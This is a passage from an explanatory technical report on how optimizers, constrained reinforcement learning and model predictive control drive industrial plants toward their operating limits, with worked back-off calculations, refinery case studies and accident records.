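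They found the same pattern outside linear programming when they designed a truss, a frame of thin bars, to be as stiff as possible under one load for a fixed total weight. Under a different force only 1% as large, the truss had 17 times the compliance, a measure of how much a structure gives. A second design, which allowed for stray forces up to 10% of the main load, was only about 0.2% less stiff under the main load, and its compliance stayed nearly the same under the stray forces.

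Some of the fragility comes from how people formulate a problem. *Revisiting Degeneracy, Strict Feasibility, Stability, in Linear Programming* (2022) examines NETLIB problems that have no strictly feasible point, meaning no solution that satisfies every inequality with room to spare. Reformulating one of them, named brandy, to remove this defect made the model less sensitive to tiny data errors. NETLIB is also not a sample of plant controllers. A predictive controller measures the plant again after each move and can correct an error that a one-time plan would leave in place. The 13 failures show that an optimal solution can be fragile, but they don't give a failure rate for running plants.

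A robust optimizer can still end at a limit, but a tighter one. If the thermometer in the temperature example can read up to 0.5 °C low, a robust energy-only controller would hold the reading at 26.5 °C. At the shadow price of 2, the extra half degree of back-off costs 1 an hour. The next section covers how engineers calculate back-off from the plant's normal variation.

### Learning with a budget for violations

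Researchers usually put limits into reinforcement learning with a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action. Every step earns a reward $r$ and incurs a safety cost $c$, for example 1 for each minute above a certain temperature. A policy $\pi$ chooses the actions. The learner looks for the policy that solves

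$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d, \qquad J_k(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t k(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

where $k$ is either $r$ or $c$, and $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$. The number $d$ is the budget for expected safety cost, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight.

Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the best policy within a safety budget uses all of it if every policy that would be best without the budget exceeds it. Their proof covers finite sets of states and actions, and it works by mixing policies. Suppose the budget allows an average of 10 minutes a day above a temperature limit. Policy A earns 50 a day and spends 4 minutes above the limit. Policy B, the best policy if there were no budget, earns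 80 and spends 24 minutes above it. Running B on a random 30% of days and A on the rest earns 59 a day on average and uses exactly 10 minutes, so A isn't the best policy within the budget. The same argument rules out any other policy that leaves some of the budget unused. A plant wouldn't have to alternate between A and B, because a single policy that randomizes its actions can produce the same averages.

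This resembles the corner argument, since both depend on averages, but here using the full limit means exceeding the temperature. A policy that uses its whole budget of 10 minutes a day is above the temperature for 10 minutes a day on average, whereas a controller that holds 27 °C under a 27 °C limit stays within it. Discounting can also understate later violations. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a decision every five minutes, a violation a little over eight hours from now counts only 37% as much as one now.

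Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual way to solve a CMDP, which is to find

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0} \max_\pi \; J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_c(\pi) - d).$$

Here $\lambda$ is again a shadow price, in reward per unit of safety budget. Such methods limit violations only on average, so Rao and colleagues propose learning one value function from both the reward and the safety margin in each state. In theory, the final policy then stays safe at all times. In simulated control tasks, neural-network versions had nearly zero violations.

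A CMDP's best policy may use the whole budget, but a learner may not find that policy. Fan and colleagues observe that standard gradient methods, which improve a policy in small steps, "often settle in the feasible interior" and leave some of the budget unused. Many of these methods check only whether a policy is within the limit, which doesn't indicate how much of the budget it should use. In addition, the theorem applies to a neural network only if the network can represent a policy as good as the best one.

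Fan and colleagues treated the unused budget as a missed opportunity and designed a method to use it. At each step, the method estimates which change to the policy would raise the reward fastest and which would raise the safety cost fastest. It removes from the first change any part that would affect the safety cost, then adds a correction proportional to the policy's distance from the budget. The correction lowers the safety cost if the policy is over budget and raises it if the policy is under.

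On a simulated navigation task, the new method earned more reward than two existing methods and kept the cost near the limit, while the other two settled well inside it. The paper counts closeness to the limit as a merit in itself. However, it covers only one task and doesn't claim that the ranking holds elsewhere, and its convergence proofs assume exact gradients, which a learner working from samples doesn't have. The result still shows that ordinary training can leave unplanned slack. A plant shouldn't count that slack as safety margin, because a better algorithm could remove it without any change to the limit.

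The method can also overshoot the best policy when the limit shouldn't bind. In the temperature example with wear included, the optimum is 25 °C and the limit is 27 °C. With only one setpoint, no change can raise the reward without also changing the temperature, so only the correction toward the limit remains, which would raise the temperature to 27 °C and the total cost from 95 to 95.8. The multiplier there would be −0.8, which the KKT conditions don't allow because it is negative. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the limit's boundary can contain points that aren't optimal, and that their multiplier is valid only where the result is also a local optimum over the whole allowed region. So an engineer would need to know that the limit binds at the optimum before using the method.

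### When the optimum stays inside the limits

A limit has no effect if the best operating point already satisfies it with room to spare. A limit on chiller capacity, for example, may bind on the hottest afternoons but have a shadow price of zero all winter. Plant data from such a period provide little evidence of how close to the limit the controller would go under heavier load.

Rising energy use can stop a controller before it reaches its limit, just as the wear term can. If warmer chilled water required much more pumping in a plant than in those ASHRAE analyzed, total energy use could be lowest at a temperature below the maximum, and a controller that minimized only energy would stop there. Whether such a controller goes to its limit therefore depends partly on the equipment.

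Some objectives have a target inside the limits. Schiffer and Janson (2025), in *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, study a controller with the cost $qx^2 + ru^2$, where $x$ is the distance from a target, $u$ is the control effort, and $q$ and $r$ are fixed weights. One of their examples is keeping a room near a certain temperature without using much energy. The best rules they consider are linear until the expected next temperature would cross a limit. Suppose the linear rule halves the room's distance from its target at each step, and the upper limit is 1 °C above the target. If the room is 1.6 °C too warm, the rule brings the expected temperature to 0.8 °C above the target. If it is 3 °C too warm, halving would leave it 1.5 °C above, so the controller cools harder and brings the expected temperature to exactly 1 °C above. A controller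 with a central target can end up at a limit after a large disturbance, but its cost doesn't reward staying there.

Schiffer and Janson's proof distinguishes limits tight enough to affect the best control rule from limits so loose that the problem is "approximately unconstrained". Their safety condition applies to the expected temperature, so random disturbances can still push the actual temperature past the limit. If the disturbances are normally distributed, no controller can keep the actual temperature inside a fixed band indefinitely.

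Designers can also keep a controller away from a limit by adding back-off, setting a smaller safety budget than the plant could tolerate, or putting a separate safety filter between the optimizer and the equipment. A filter that acts only near the boundary, however, still lets the optimizer use the margin up to that point. A penalty for coming close can also work, but only if it is larger than the limit's shadow price. In the energy-only example, each degree above 26 °C saves 2, so a penalty of 1 per degree would not stop the controller from going to 27 °C. A penalty of 3 would hold it at 26 °C. If the price of electricity then doubled, each degree would save 4, and the controller would go to 27 °C even though the penalty and the limit had not changed.

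## How does steadier control become operation closer to the limit?

Back-off absorbs a plant's variation, but it costs money wherever the objective keeps improving right up to the limit. Advanced process control (APC), the process industry's name for multivariable supervisory control, can recover some of that money. The controller reduces the variation, and the plant's average operating point then moves closer to the limit.

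Hans Heinz Eder, a control consultant, describes the method as "squeeze the variance and shift the mean" in Control Global's *Where to Find Payback for Advanced Control*. In his example, a furnace heats the feed to a reactor. Hotter feed reacts better, but the metal of the furnace tubes limits the temperature. The setpoint has to stay safely below that limit, but it can move closer if the temperature varies less. McBul, who heads process control at a refinery and petrochemical complex in Oman, wrote in 2024 that engineers have to reduce variability before they can use the "comfort zone" that operators keep.

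### The back-off formula

Suppose a temperature $x$ has an upper limit $L$, and the staff accept readings above it for a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the time. This requirement is a chance constraint:

$$\mathbb{P}(x > L) \le \varepsilon.$$

To turn it into a setpoint, engineers usually assume that the readings follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve. The share of readings above $L$ then depends only on how many standard deviations, $\sigma$, separate the average from the limit. For any $\varepsilon$, tables of the normal curve give the number $z$ of standard deviations that leaves exactly that share above the limit. It is 1.645 for 5% and 3 for about 0.14%. The highest average that satisfies the constraint is

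$$\text{average} = L - z\sigma.$$

With a limit of 30 °C, an allowance of 5% and a standard deviation of 1.25 °C, the back-off is 2.06 °C and the average is 27.94 °C. If a better controller halves the standard deviation to 0.625 °C, the back-off falls to 1.03 °C and the average can rise to 28.97 °C. The temperature still exceeds the limit 5% of the time.

The 5% is a convention. Muske and Finegan (*Analysis of a Class of Statistical Techniques for Estimating the Economic Benefit*, 2002) found it in several industry papers on one version of the method, with no justification. Xu, Huang and Tamayo (*Assessment of Economic Performance of Model Predictive Control through Variance/Constraint Tuning*, 2006) use a back-off of $2\sigma$ for the same 5%, because about 95% of a normal curve lies within two standard deviations of its average. Only half of the remainder lies above the upper limit, so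 their rule allows violations of that limit about 2.3% of the time. Zhao, Su and colleagues (*LQG benchmarking for Economic Control Performance*, 2008) keep $2\sigma$ for measured quantities but use $3\sigma$ for valve positions and motor speeds, where they say practice allows no violations.

The formula also treats each limit separately. If a plant runs at ten limits and exceeds each one independently 5% of the time, it exceeds at least one of them 40% of the time.

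### What the plant gives up

Suppose damage begins at 32 °C, two degrees above the stated limit. The normal curve gives the following shares of time for the same plant in four conditions.

| Condition | Standard deviation (°C) | Average (°C) | Time above 30 °C | Time above 32 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old control | 1.25 | 27.94 | 5% | 0.06% |
| Better control, same average | 0.625 | 27.94 | 0.05% | Almost none |
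| Better control, average moved up | 0.625 | 28.97 | 5% | Less than 0.0001% |
| Old variation returns, average still up | 1.25 | 28.97 | 20.5% | 0.8% |

While the better controller works, the plant is safer than under the old one, even with the higher average. The temperature exceeds the limit as often as before but by half as much, and it almost never reaches 32 °C. But the plant has given up the one degree of margin that protected it against losing the controller. If the old variation returns and nobody lowers the average, the plant spends 20.5% of the time above its limit and about 13 times as long above 32 °C as it originally did.

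So the result depends on how much of the year the plant runs without the controller. In this example, the plant spends more total time above 32 °C than it originally did once the old variation is present for more than about 8% of the year. An older Oil & Gas Journal article, *Best practices improve control system performance*, cites average uptimes for advanced control of 86% in a Shell survey and 77% in a study of ethylene plants. At 86% uptime, the plant would spend nearly twice as long above 32 °C as it did under the old control, and at 77%, about three times as long.

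Those multiples are a bad case, because they are based on the assumptions that all of the old variation comes back whenever the supervisory controller is off and that operators leave the average where it was. McBul's project, on a distillation column that splits naphtha, reduced variation partly by retuning the basic loops and filtering sensor signals, and those improvements would remain with the supervisory controller off. Operators who like a comfort zone will probably lower the setpoint when they take over by hand.

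A sticking valve or a fouled heat exchanger can also bring variation back while the controller is still running, and then nobody has an obvious reason to lower the setpoint. Desborough and Miller's *Increasing Customer Value of Industrial Control Performance Monitoring*, a paper from the control vendor Honeywell, reports that installed controllers "in many cases operate very poorly". If a laboratory measures the product once a day, staff would need about 11 days of samples for a 90% chance of detecting a doubled standard deviation, using a test with a 5% false-alarm rate. An online estimate can reveal the change much sooner if it is sound.

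A constant error also does more harm when the back-off is smaller. If the thermometer reads half a degree low, the plant exceeds 30 °C about 11% of the time under the old control and 20% of the time under the steadier control with the raised average. A constant error doesn't change the standard deviation, which measures how much the readings vary.

### How well the normal curve fits

The formula works when disturbances are normally distributed. *Sensitivity-based dynamic performance assessment for model predictive control with Gaussian noise* (2022) moved two limits inward by three standard deviations in a simulation. The two quantities then crossed the original limits 0.10% and 0.20% of the time, compared with about 0.13% in theory.

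Muske and Finegan tested the method on a real distillation column that concentrates ethanol. The product had to be at least 74% ethanol by weight, so the back-off is above the limit. Under manual control, the product averaged 79.82% with a standard deviation of 2.495. After they improved the control, the average was 74.54% and the standard deviation 0.263. The average's distance from the limit shrank from 5.82 points to 0.54, but the share of readings below the limit barely changed, from 4.2% to 4.3%.

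This is squeeze-and-shift as the textbooks describe it, but the normal curve fits the column poorly. From the averages and standard deviations, it predicts violation rates of 1.0% before the change and 2.0% after. The actual rate under manual control was about four times the prediction because those readings clustered around two values. The observed rates also rest on few readings. At one sample every two minutes, the 4.2% before the change is about five readings, and the 4.3% after it is about two. If the variation returned to its old level while the average stayed at its new one, the normal curve would put roughly 41% of the product below the limit.

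An engineer who knows only the average and the standard deviation can use a bound that holds for any distribution. Keeping the chance of crossing the limit to at most 5% then requires a back-off of $4.36\sigma$, which is 2.7 °C in the temperature example even with the better controller. Few plants would accept a back-off that large, so in practice they rely on an assumed distribution whose tails they have not checked.

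The standard deviation may change when the average moves. Lew Gordon's *Profitable Process Control*, from the magazine Control Engineering, warns that control is typically harder near a constraint, where the process may respond more strongly and valves may have less room to move. It describes the main benefit of advanced control as the chance to drive a process to "a point where control is more difficult but also more profitable". A standard deviation measured at an average of 27.94 °C may therefore understate the variation at an average of 28.97 °C.

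Steadying one quantity can make another less steady. Xu and colleagues describe this as a way to raise profit. The controller transfers variation from a quantity that affects profit to one that doesn't, which they accept as long as the second quantity stays within its limits. For example, a chiller plant might hold its air temperature nearly constant by letting its water flow vary more. The temperature records would show an improvement, but the pumps would have less spare capacity.

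One version of the method can even take a plant past its limit. It applies where the plant already exceeds the limit too often, and it replaces the stated limit with the value that readings exceed 5% of the time. Suppose the limit is 30 °C and the temperature averages 29 °C with a standard deviation of 1.25 °C, so the plant exceeds the limit about 21% of the time. The substitute limit is then 31.06 °C. If better control halves the standard deviation, the method allows the average to rise to 30.03 °C, and the plant spends more than half its time above 30 °C. Muske and Finegan reject this version and argue that if the plant needs a more realistic limit, engineering, operations and economics should determine it.

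### Weighing the gain against the penalty

The back-off formula sets how often a plant may cross a limit without accounting for what a crossing costs. In *Risky Business*, Pierre Latour argues that this cost should determine the setpoint. Latour co-wrote a 1986 report that Muske and Finegan cite as a source for the conventional method, and he later sold an alternative through his consultancy, Clifftent. He objects that the conventional calculation assumes the plant starts from the best average for its existing variation, gives no credit for reducing variation around an unchanged average, and assumes the plant will move to the best new average.

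In Latour's method, an engineer estimates the profit at each value of a controlled quantity. Profit rises toward the limit, because running closer to it earns more, and falls beyond it, often abruptly. Latour compares the shape of this curve to a tent with a cliff. Operators forecast the distribution of the quantity's values in the near term. The engineer calculates the average profit over that distribution for every possible setpoint, picks the setpoint with the highest average, and repeats the work whenever conditions change.

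Antibody manufacturing has a cliff of this kind. *A predictive modular approach to constraint satisfaction under uncertainty* (2025) examines a process in which the most profitable level of one sugar pattern on the antibody is 35%, also the lowest level the maker can accept. Below 35% the product is waste, and above it profit falls more gradually, so the paper counts both losses.

Latour's example is the pour point of gas oil, the temperature below which the oil stops flowing. Its limit is 30 °C, and a profit index of 100 represents perfect control exactly at that limit.

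| Standard deviation (°C) | Average pour point (°C) | Profit index |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 28.00 | 85.27 |
| 1.25 | 28.36 (best for this variation) | 86.00 |
| 0.625 | 28.36 | 92.95 |
| 0.625 | 28.81 (best for this variation) | 94.45 |
| 1.25 | 28.81 | 85.00 |

Better control and the new average together raise the index by 8.45. The steadier product alone accounts for 6.95 of that, so the refinery could get 82% of the benefit without operating any closer to the limit. Conventional accounting leaves out this part, so a control project that has to justify its cost gets credit only for shifting the average, which gives the people who propose such projects a reason to promise a shift.

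Moving from 28.36 to 28.81 °C gains 1.50 while the better control lasts and loses 1.00 if the old variation returns. The move therefore produces a net gain if the better control works more than 40% of the time, and the uptimes in Oil & Gas Journal are well above that. When the limit is a product specification and a bad batch only costs money, moving closer is a reasonable bet even with an unreliable controller.

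Latour's method also raises the refinery's average by only 0.45 °C, whereas the 5% rule would raise it by 1.03 °C, from 27.94 to 28.97 °C. If the variation is normally distributed, his best settings violate the limit about 9.5% of the time under the old control and 2.8% under the new. In his example, there is no economic basis for holding the violation rate constant, as the conventional 5% rule does.

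### Penalties that nobody has measured

A simplified version shows what the calculation needs to know. Suppose profit rises by $a$ an hour for each degree, and the plant pays a penalty of $D$ an hour whenever it is above the limit. Raising the average by a small amount brings in $a$ per degree but pushes more of the curve past the limit. The gain and the extra penalty balance where

$$\varphi(z) = \frac{a\sigma}{D},$$

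in which $\varphi(z)$ is the height of the standard normal curve $z$ standard deviations from its center. With $a = 4$, $\sigma = 0.625$ and $D = 100$, the best back-off is 1.5 °C, and the plant is above its limit 0.9% of the time. If the penalty is 10,000, the best back-off is 2.4 °C, and the plant is above the limit for about half an hour a year.

A penalty 100 times larger adds less than a degree of back-off only because a normal curve falls off so steeply, so a rough guess at the penalty may not be good enough if temperatures don't follow one. If the plant loses its controller 1% of the time and the standard deviation is then 2.5 °C, the same 2.4 °C back-off leaves it above the limit for about 15 hours a year instead of half an hour. A year of ordinary records might contain too few such hours to reveal the problem.

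Latour's list of everyday trade-offs includes a case of this kind, the pressure of the drilling mud in an oil well. Lowering the pressure saves money, but it has to stay above that of the reservoir to prevent a blowout like the one at Deepwater Horizon. No crew has recorded enough blowouts to estimate how their probability rises as the pressure falls. The penalty for a blowout is just as hard to estimate, since it includes deaths and perhaps the end of the company. Maximizing average profit can also lead a company to accept a small chance of ruin, after which it could not earn the money back.

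The method is reliable for quantities like pour point, where violations are frequent and a refinery can price them. For rare disasters, it multiplies an invented penalty by an extrapolated probability, so its output is only as reliable as those two numbers. Still, using it requires someone to state both numbers, which the 5% rule leaves implicit.

### How far targets can move, and how far they will

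A 2017 article in *Chemical Engineering Progress*, the magazine of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, gives a related warning. Specialists can estimate how much a new controller will reduce the variation and therefore how far a target can move. The people who run the plant decide how far it will move, and according to the article, others treat that decision casually.

The article gives those people a reason for caution that is missing from the formula. A product might meet its specification and still perform badly once the plant moves its target closer to the specification limit. For example, a maker of roofing shingles with a ten-year guarantee relies on accelerated aging tests, which capture some kinds of wear better than others. If shingles start to fail after five years, the claims could bankrupt the company. The old, wider margin may have protected customers from faults that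 the tests didn't measure.

Some plants do move their averages nearly as close to the limits as their variation allows. Xu and colleagues analyzed 26.5 hours of data from an industrial hydrotreater, a unit that removes sulfur and nitrogen from gas oil, under predictive control. They calculated how much the unit would gain if it had no variation and ran exactly at its best limits. Moving the averages without reducing the variation would have captured only 6.7% of that gain, so the unit was already running about as close to its limits as their $2\sigma$ rule allowed. Their software offered two sets of changes for reaching 80% of the gain, one that reduced the variation and one that relaxed the limits. The calculation valued both in the same way and did not include any check on whether the looser limits would be safe.

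An optimizer placed above the controller moves the setpoints toward the limits itself. In Gordon's reactor example in Control Engineering, the specifications were at least 75% of one ingredient and at least 120 °F. Whoever configured the optimizer set its limits at 75.5% and 120.5 °F to leave room for variation. Once active, it quickly lowered both setpoints to those limits, then raised production until it reached the limit on feed. The operator's job was now to choose and check the limits. The only back-off left on the two quantities was half a percentage point and half a degree, and the optimizer would have removed that margin too if someone had entered 75% and 120 °F.

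## What do decades of predictive control in refineries show about margins?

Since the 1970s, oil companies have used model predictive control (MPC) to run units close to their limits. That record is long enough to check whether plants moved closer to the limits, whether they stayed there, and how much anyone knows about the effect on safety.

### From one furnace to thousands of controllers

Engineers at Shell Oil first applied their version of MPC in 1973, according to *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology* (Qin and Badgwell, 2003). Cutler and Ramaker presented it in 1979 as dynamic matrix control (DMC), with results from a furnace. To build the model, engineers change an input and record how each output responds. Suppose one more unit of fuel raises a furnace's outlet temperature by 1 °C after one minute, 3 °C after two, and 4 °C from the third minute on. If the controller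 adds one unit now and removes half a unit a minute later, it adds the two responses together and predicts temperatures 1, 2.5, 2.5 and 2 °C above the starting value over the next four minutes. The dynamic matrix holds response values like these for each pair of input and output. The controller uses the matrix to choose input changes that bring the predicted outputs close to their setpoints, with a penalty on large changes.

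Richalet and colleagues published a similar method in 1976. They argued that steadier control is profitable mainly because it lets operators move a setpoint closer to a limit. This argument became the standard economic case for MPC, despite later objections such as Latour's.

The first version of DMC had no systematic way to handle limits. On catalytic cracking units, Shell's engineers added an equation whenever a predicted input came too close to an absolute limit. In 1983 they presented a version that included limits on inputs and outputs in the calculation by solving a quadratic program, an optimization with squared terms in the objective and linear limits. Shell found this version especially profitable for moving a plant from one set of limits to another.

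By 1999, vendors had reported more than 4,600 MPC applications to Qin and Badgwell, over twice as many as five years earlier. Refining accounted for 67% of those that the vendors classified by industry. The vendors decided what counted as one application, and sizes ranged from a single variable to several hundred. The total excludes controllers that oil companies built themselves under license, and it counts installations, so it doesn't show how many controllers were still running. Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues report in *Model Predictive Control in Industry* that Saudi Aramco alone maintained over 100 MPC controllers at 20 facilities by 2015.

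### How the controller picks a target and gets there

A refinery has several layers of control. In the typical arrangement that Qin and Badgwell describe, an optimizer for the whole plant runs every day, an optimizer for each unit runs every hour, the MPC runs every minute, and the basic loops run every second. The MPC usually makes two separate calculations in each cycle.

The first finds the best steady operating point. Darby, Harmse and Nikolaou, in *MPC*, call this step target selection. It uses the model's gains, which are the amounts by which each output eventually moves when an input changes by one unit. A simple version is the linear program

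$$\min_{u_s}\; c^\top u_s \quad \text{subject to} \quad u_{\min} \le u_s \le u_{\max}, \quad y_{\min} \le G u_s + b \le y_{\max}.$$

Here $u_s$ lists the inputs, such as feed rate and furnace temperature, and $c$ lists their costs, with a negative cost for anything that earns money. $G$ holds the gains. The correction $b$ includes the gap between the latest measurements and the model's predictions. As in any linear program, the target lies at a corner of the allowed region. Noise or model error can move that corner from one minute to the next, so engineers often slow the optimizer down. Several vendors instead use a quadratic program, whose target can lie inside the limits.

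The second calculation plans the moves that take the plant to the target. Most products minimize something close to

$$\sum_{j=1}^{P}\left(\lVert y_{k+j}-y^r_{k+j}\rVert_Q^2+\lVert s_j\rVert_T^2\right)+\sum_{j=0}^{M-1}\left(\lVert u_{k+j}-u_s\rVert_R^2+\lVert \Delta u_{k+j}\rVert_S^2\right),$$

where $P$ and $M$ are the numbers of future steps over which the controller predicts outputs and plans moves. The four terms penalize outputs that leave their desired path $y^r$, violations $s_j$ of the output limits, inputs away from their targets, and large moves $\Delta u$. The weights $Q$, $T$, $R$ and $S$ set the relative importance of each term.

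The penalty on $s_j$ means the controller can plan to break an output limit. All the products Qin and Badgwell surveyed enforce hard limits on inputs, so a setpoint can't leave its permitted range. But nearly all treat limits on outputs such as temperatures as soft when they plan moves, because a large disturbance can make it impossible to satisfy them all.

Suppose that after a disturbance, a unit's violations of its pressure and temperature limits must total at least 3 units. If the controller penalizes squared violations and gives pressure twice the weight, it would violate the pressure limit by 1 unit and the temperature limit by 2, even though the pressure limit is more important. Later products let engineers rank the limits. With pressure ranked first, the controller would keep to the pressure limit and violate the temperature limit by all 3 units.

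The software also has weak points that matter more when a plant runs near a limit:

- Most products detect a sensor that fails completely but not one that drifts within its normal range. If a sensor that engineers have marked as noncritical fails, two of the leading products carry on with the model's prediction in place of the reading.
- If a critical sensor fails, the same two products switch off at once. One of them also switches off when a large disturbance leaves it unable to steady a quantity such as a tank level. The operators then take over at the moment when the plant most needs correcting.
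- Models based on plant tests mostly interpolate between test points, and Qin and Badgwell warn against expecting accurate predictions outside the tested range. A model tested around the operators' old, cautious settings may therefore be less accurate at the limits where the optimizer puts the plant.

### Where the operators' cushion went

The most detailed before-and-after record comes from Conoco's Humber refinery in England, which put new controls on its fluid catalytic cracking (FCC) unit in 1990. An FCC unit breaks heavy oil into gasoline and other light products with a hot powdered catalyst. The catalyst circulates between a reactor and a regenerator, where air burns off accumulated carbon. Rowlands, Konuk and Kleinschrodt compared the unit's daily averages with its limits in *FCCU Advanced Controls Increase Feed Rate and Column Stability*.

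| Quantity | Before | After | Limit | Room before | Room after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure drop across the slide valve for regenerated catalyst | 7.5 psi | 5–6 psi | At least 5 psi | 2.5 psi | 0–1 psi |
| Opening of the throttle valve on the main column's overhead gas | 45% | 55–60% | At most 60% | 15 points | 0–5 points |
| Pressure drop across the main distillation column | 4.5 psi | 5–6 psi | At most 6 psi | 1.5 psi | 0–1 psi |

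Many other quantities also moved closer to their limits. The controllers adjusted five quantities, including feed rate, air rate and reactor temperature. Each had its own group of limits, and the designers intended it to settle against one of them. This is the corner solution of a linear program with five decisions and five binding limits. Conoco also ran an optimizer above these controllers, with a nonlinear model that could have found a best point inside the limits. Rowlands and colleagues report that the optimizer typically didn't find one there. Feed rate was at its maximum most of the time.

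Conoco switched to a new catalyst and got better feed at about the same time as it added the controllers, and all three changes helped to raise the feed rate. Rowlands and colleagues credit the controls with 3,000 barrels a day of the increase. A higher feed rate from any cause would raise the pressure drop across the column, so the last row of the table can't be attributed to the controls alone. Two of the three authors worked for Setpoint, which designed the controls.

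The pressure drop across the slide valve bears most directly on safety, because a large enough drop keeps catalyst flowing the right way and helps stop hydrocarbons from reaching the air in the regenerator. If a fault cut the pressure drop by 2 psi before any controller reacted, it would still be 0.5 psi above its limit at the old operating point, but 1 to 2 psi below it at the new one. The main multivariable controller at Humber ran once a minute and a companion controller for the pressures ran every five minutes, so neither could make up for the lost margin if a fault developed in seconds. Protection against such a fault had to come from the basic loops and the automatic trips.

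Some problems became rarer at Humber even as the unit ran closer to its limits. The main column used to flood, with liquid backing up inside it, at about 40,000 barrels a day. With the new controls it reached 48,000. A quick disturbance can flood a column within minutes, and clearing it can take hours, so a steadier column can run nearer the point where flooding starts. The unit also had fewer empty or overfull vessels. Rowlands and colleagues don't count these events, but the pattern is consistent with the earlier calculation for a plant whose steadier controller is working.

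They say the margins that operators keep to prevent unexpected excursions are "reduced substantially or eliminated". Richard McCormick, whose firm installs MPC, says in Hebert (2012), *Under the Hood with MPC*, that MPC removes the operator's "safety cushion". Kern (2020), in *Understanding multi-variable control (and industry's missing advance process control metric)*, writes that automatic control captures the operators' buffer as a benefit. In a more recent case, described in PTQ (2024), the standard deviation of a regenerator's temperature fell from 4.7 to 1.7 with a commercial controller, which cuts the flow of pure oxygen until the temperature reaches its low limit.

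These people all have a product or service to sell, and they present the lost margin as a selling point. If they are biased, they probably overstate how far plants moved toward their limits. The Humber figures are stronger evidence because they compare measured values with stated limits, although they come from one successful project.

McCormick says the cushion varied with an operator's knowledge and experience, and he attributes part of the need for it to long shifts and too many units to watch. A controller doesn't tire, so it can do without that part. But the cushion also covered sensor errors, sudden equipment failures and hazards that nobody had entered as a limit, and those remain after the controller takes over.

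### How operators take the margin back

Plants don't always stay at the limits after a project ends. In *Switching off*, Howard Boder, a control consultant with 39 years in the field, describes a large optimization scheme on another FCC unit. The operators had gradually narrowed most of the ranges within which the controllers could move flows, temperatures and pressures, as well as many of the output limits. Eventually the optimizer had nothing left to adjust, and the refinery had left it switched off for quite a while. Boder calls this narrowing, or clamping, the most common problem he has seen with multivariable controllers.

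Suppose a controller may set a column's reboiler flow anywhere from 80 to 120 tons an hour. An operator who dislikes one of its moves narrows the range to 98 to 102 and never widens it again. The column now has more room before any limit at high flow. But if a disturbance later requires 90 tons, the controller can't cut the flow that far. Clamping the range this way can therefore restore margin in normal operation while weakening the controller's ability to back away from a limit.

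The FCC case looks like the reverse of Rasmussen's drift, because the many small adjustments went against the economic gradient. Boder's explanation is that operators abandon a controller that doesn't make their work easier. In Rasmussen's terms, the workload gradient can oppose the economic one, at least where operators can change the ranges themselves, as they can at most plants.

Operators also switch controllers off, sometimes because an important limit is missing or because a shift missed the training. Large controllers are more likely to be switched off because operators tend to turn off the whole controller when one part misbehaves. Forbes and colleagues give an example from a paper machine in which a correct move looks like a mistake. A disturbance pushes two moisture readings off target, and the steam supply that mainly controls the second reaches its maximum. The MPC lets the first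 reading fall below its target to bring the second closer to its own. An operator used to separate loops may think the controller has overreacted and leave it off for the rest of the shift. Forbes and colleagues also describe operators who do the opposite, handing all responsibility to the MPC and blaming it for every problem. These operators might be slow to notice that a limit is wrong.

Even a controller that stays on gets worse as feedstocks change and equipment wears. Forbes and colleagues cite a survey in which 33% of Japanese MPC users said that responding to deteriorating performance was a major problem. Updating a model requires a new plant test, which took about four days at one Saudi Aramco unit even with automated software. It also requires engineers who understand both the process and the controller, and the people who installed the system have often moved on.

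The share of time that a controller is switched on is therefore a poor guide to how close a plant runs to its limits. At Humber, the main controllers ran more than 98% of the time in their first year, well above the averages cited earlier, but a clamped controller can be on just as much. To measure how much margin a plant has given up, an analyst would need to know the ranges the operators allowed and how often the controller was stuck at the end of one.

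The overall success rate is unclear. Darby and colleagues, writing from experience, call it "uneven", with some companies consistently successful and others not. Kern, in the trade magazine Control (2018), lists degraded performance, low utilization and short life cycles as common problems, but gives no failure rate. He considers it an open question whether simpler tools could capture the same benefits, though he sells one himself. He argues more convincingly that a refinery often can't tell how much of an improvement came from the controller, because many factors affect the same temperatures and flows. The same problem makes it hard to isolate a controller's effect on safety.

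### What happened to safety

Supporters of advanced process control (APC) often claim that it makes plants safer. *General Objectives and Benefits of an Advanced Process Control System*, an industry conference paper, lists greater safety among the purposes of APC. Kern expects fewer alarms and limit violations because an automatic controller responds sooner and more consistently than a person. The claim is plausible, and the record at Humber partly supports it, but Kern gives no figures. There seems to be no published controlled comparison of accidents, trips or limit excursions in refineries with and without APC.

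Accident reports can't fill the gap, although they do show the conditions in which some of the worst accidents happened. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) investigated four well-known ones:

- At Texas City in 2005, an explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. BP's own *Fatal Accident Investigation Report* found that operators starting up a unit had skipped steps in the procedure, then overfilled and overheated a column. CSB's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) names safety culture and human factors among its key issues.
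- At Torrance in 2015, a slide valve that acted as a barrier failed, and hydrocarbons reached the air side of an FCC unit and ignited, as Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB issues report on 2015 FCC unit blast at ExxonMobil refinery* recounts. The issues in CSB's *ExxonMobil Torrance Refinery Electrostatic Precipitator Explosion* include a lack of safe operating limits and equipment that had passed its safe operating life.
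- At Superior, Wisconsin, in 2018, an FCC unit exploded during a shutdown for planned maintenance. The trade magazine Chemical Processing (2023) gives the number of injured employees as 36. Safeguards for transient operation come first among the issues in CSB's *FCC Unit Explosion and Asphalt Fire at Husky Superior Refinery* (2022).
- Near Toledo in 2022, operators responding to an upset overfilled a vessel that normally held only vapor, according to AIHA (2024), an association of industrial hygienists. Two employees died in the fire that followed. CSB's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024) includes a flood of alarms among the safety issues.

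At least three of the four incidents happened during a startup, a shutdown or an upset. Optimizers hold units near their limits mainly during steady running, and McCormick says that MPC is not designed for abnormal situations. None of the CSB's lists of main issues mentions APC. This is weak evidence that APC played no part, because the lists don't show whether investigators looked at how close each plant had been running to its limits beforehand.

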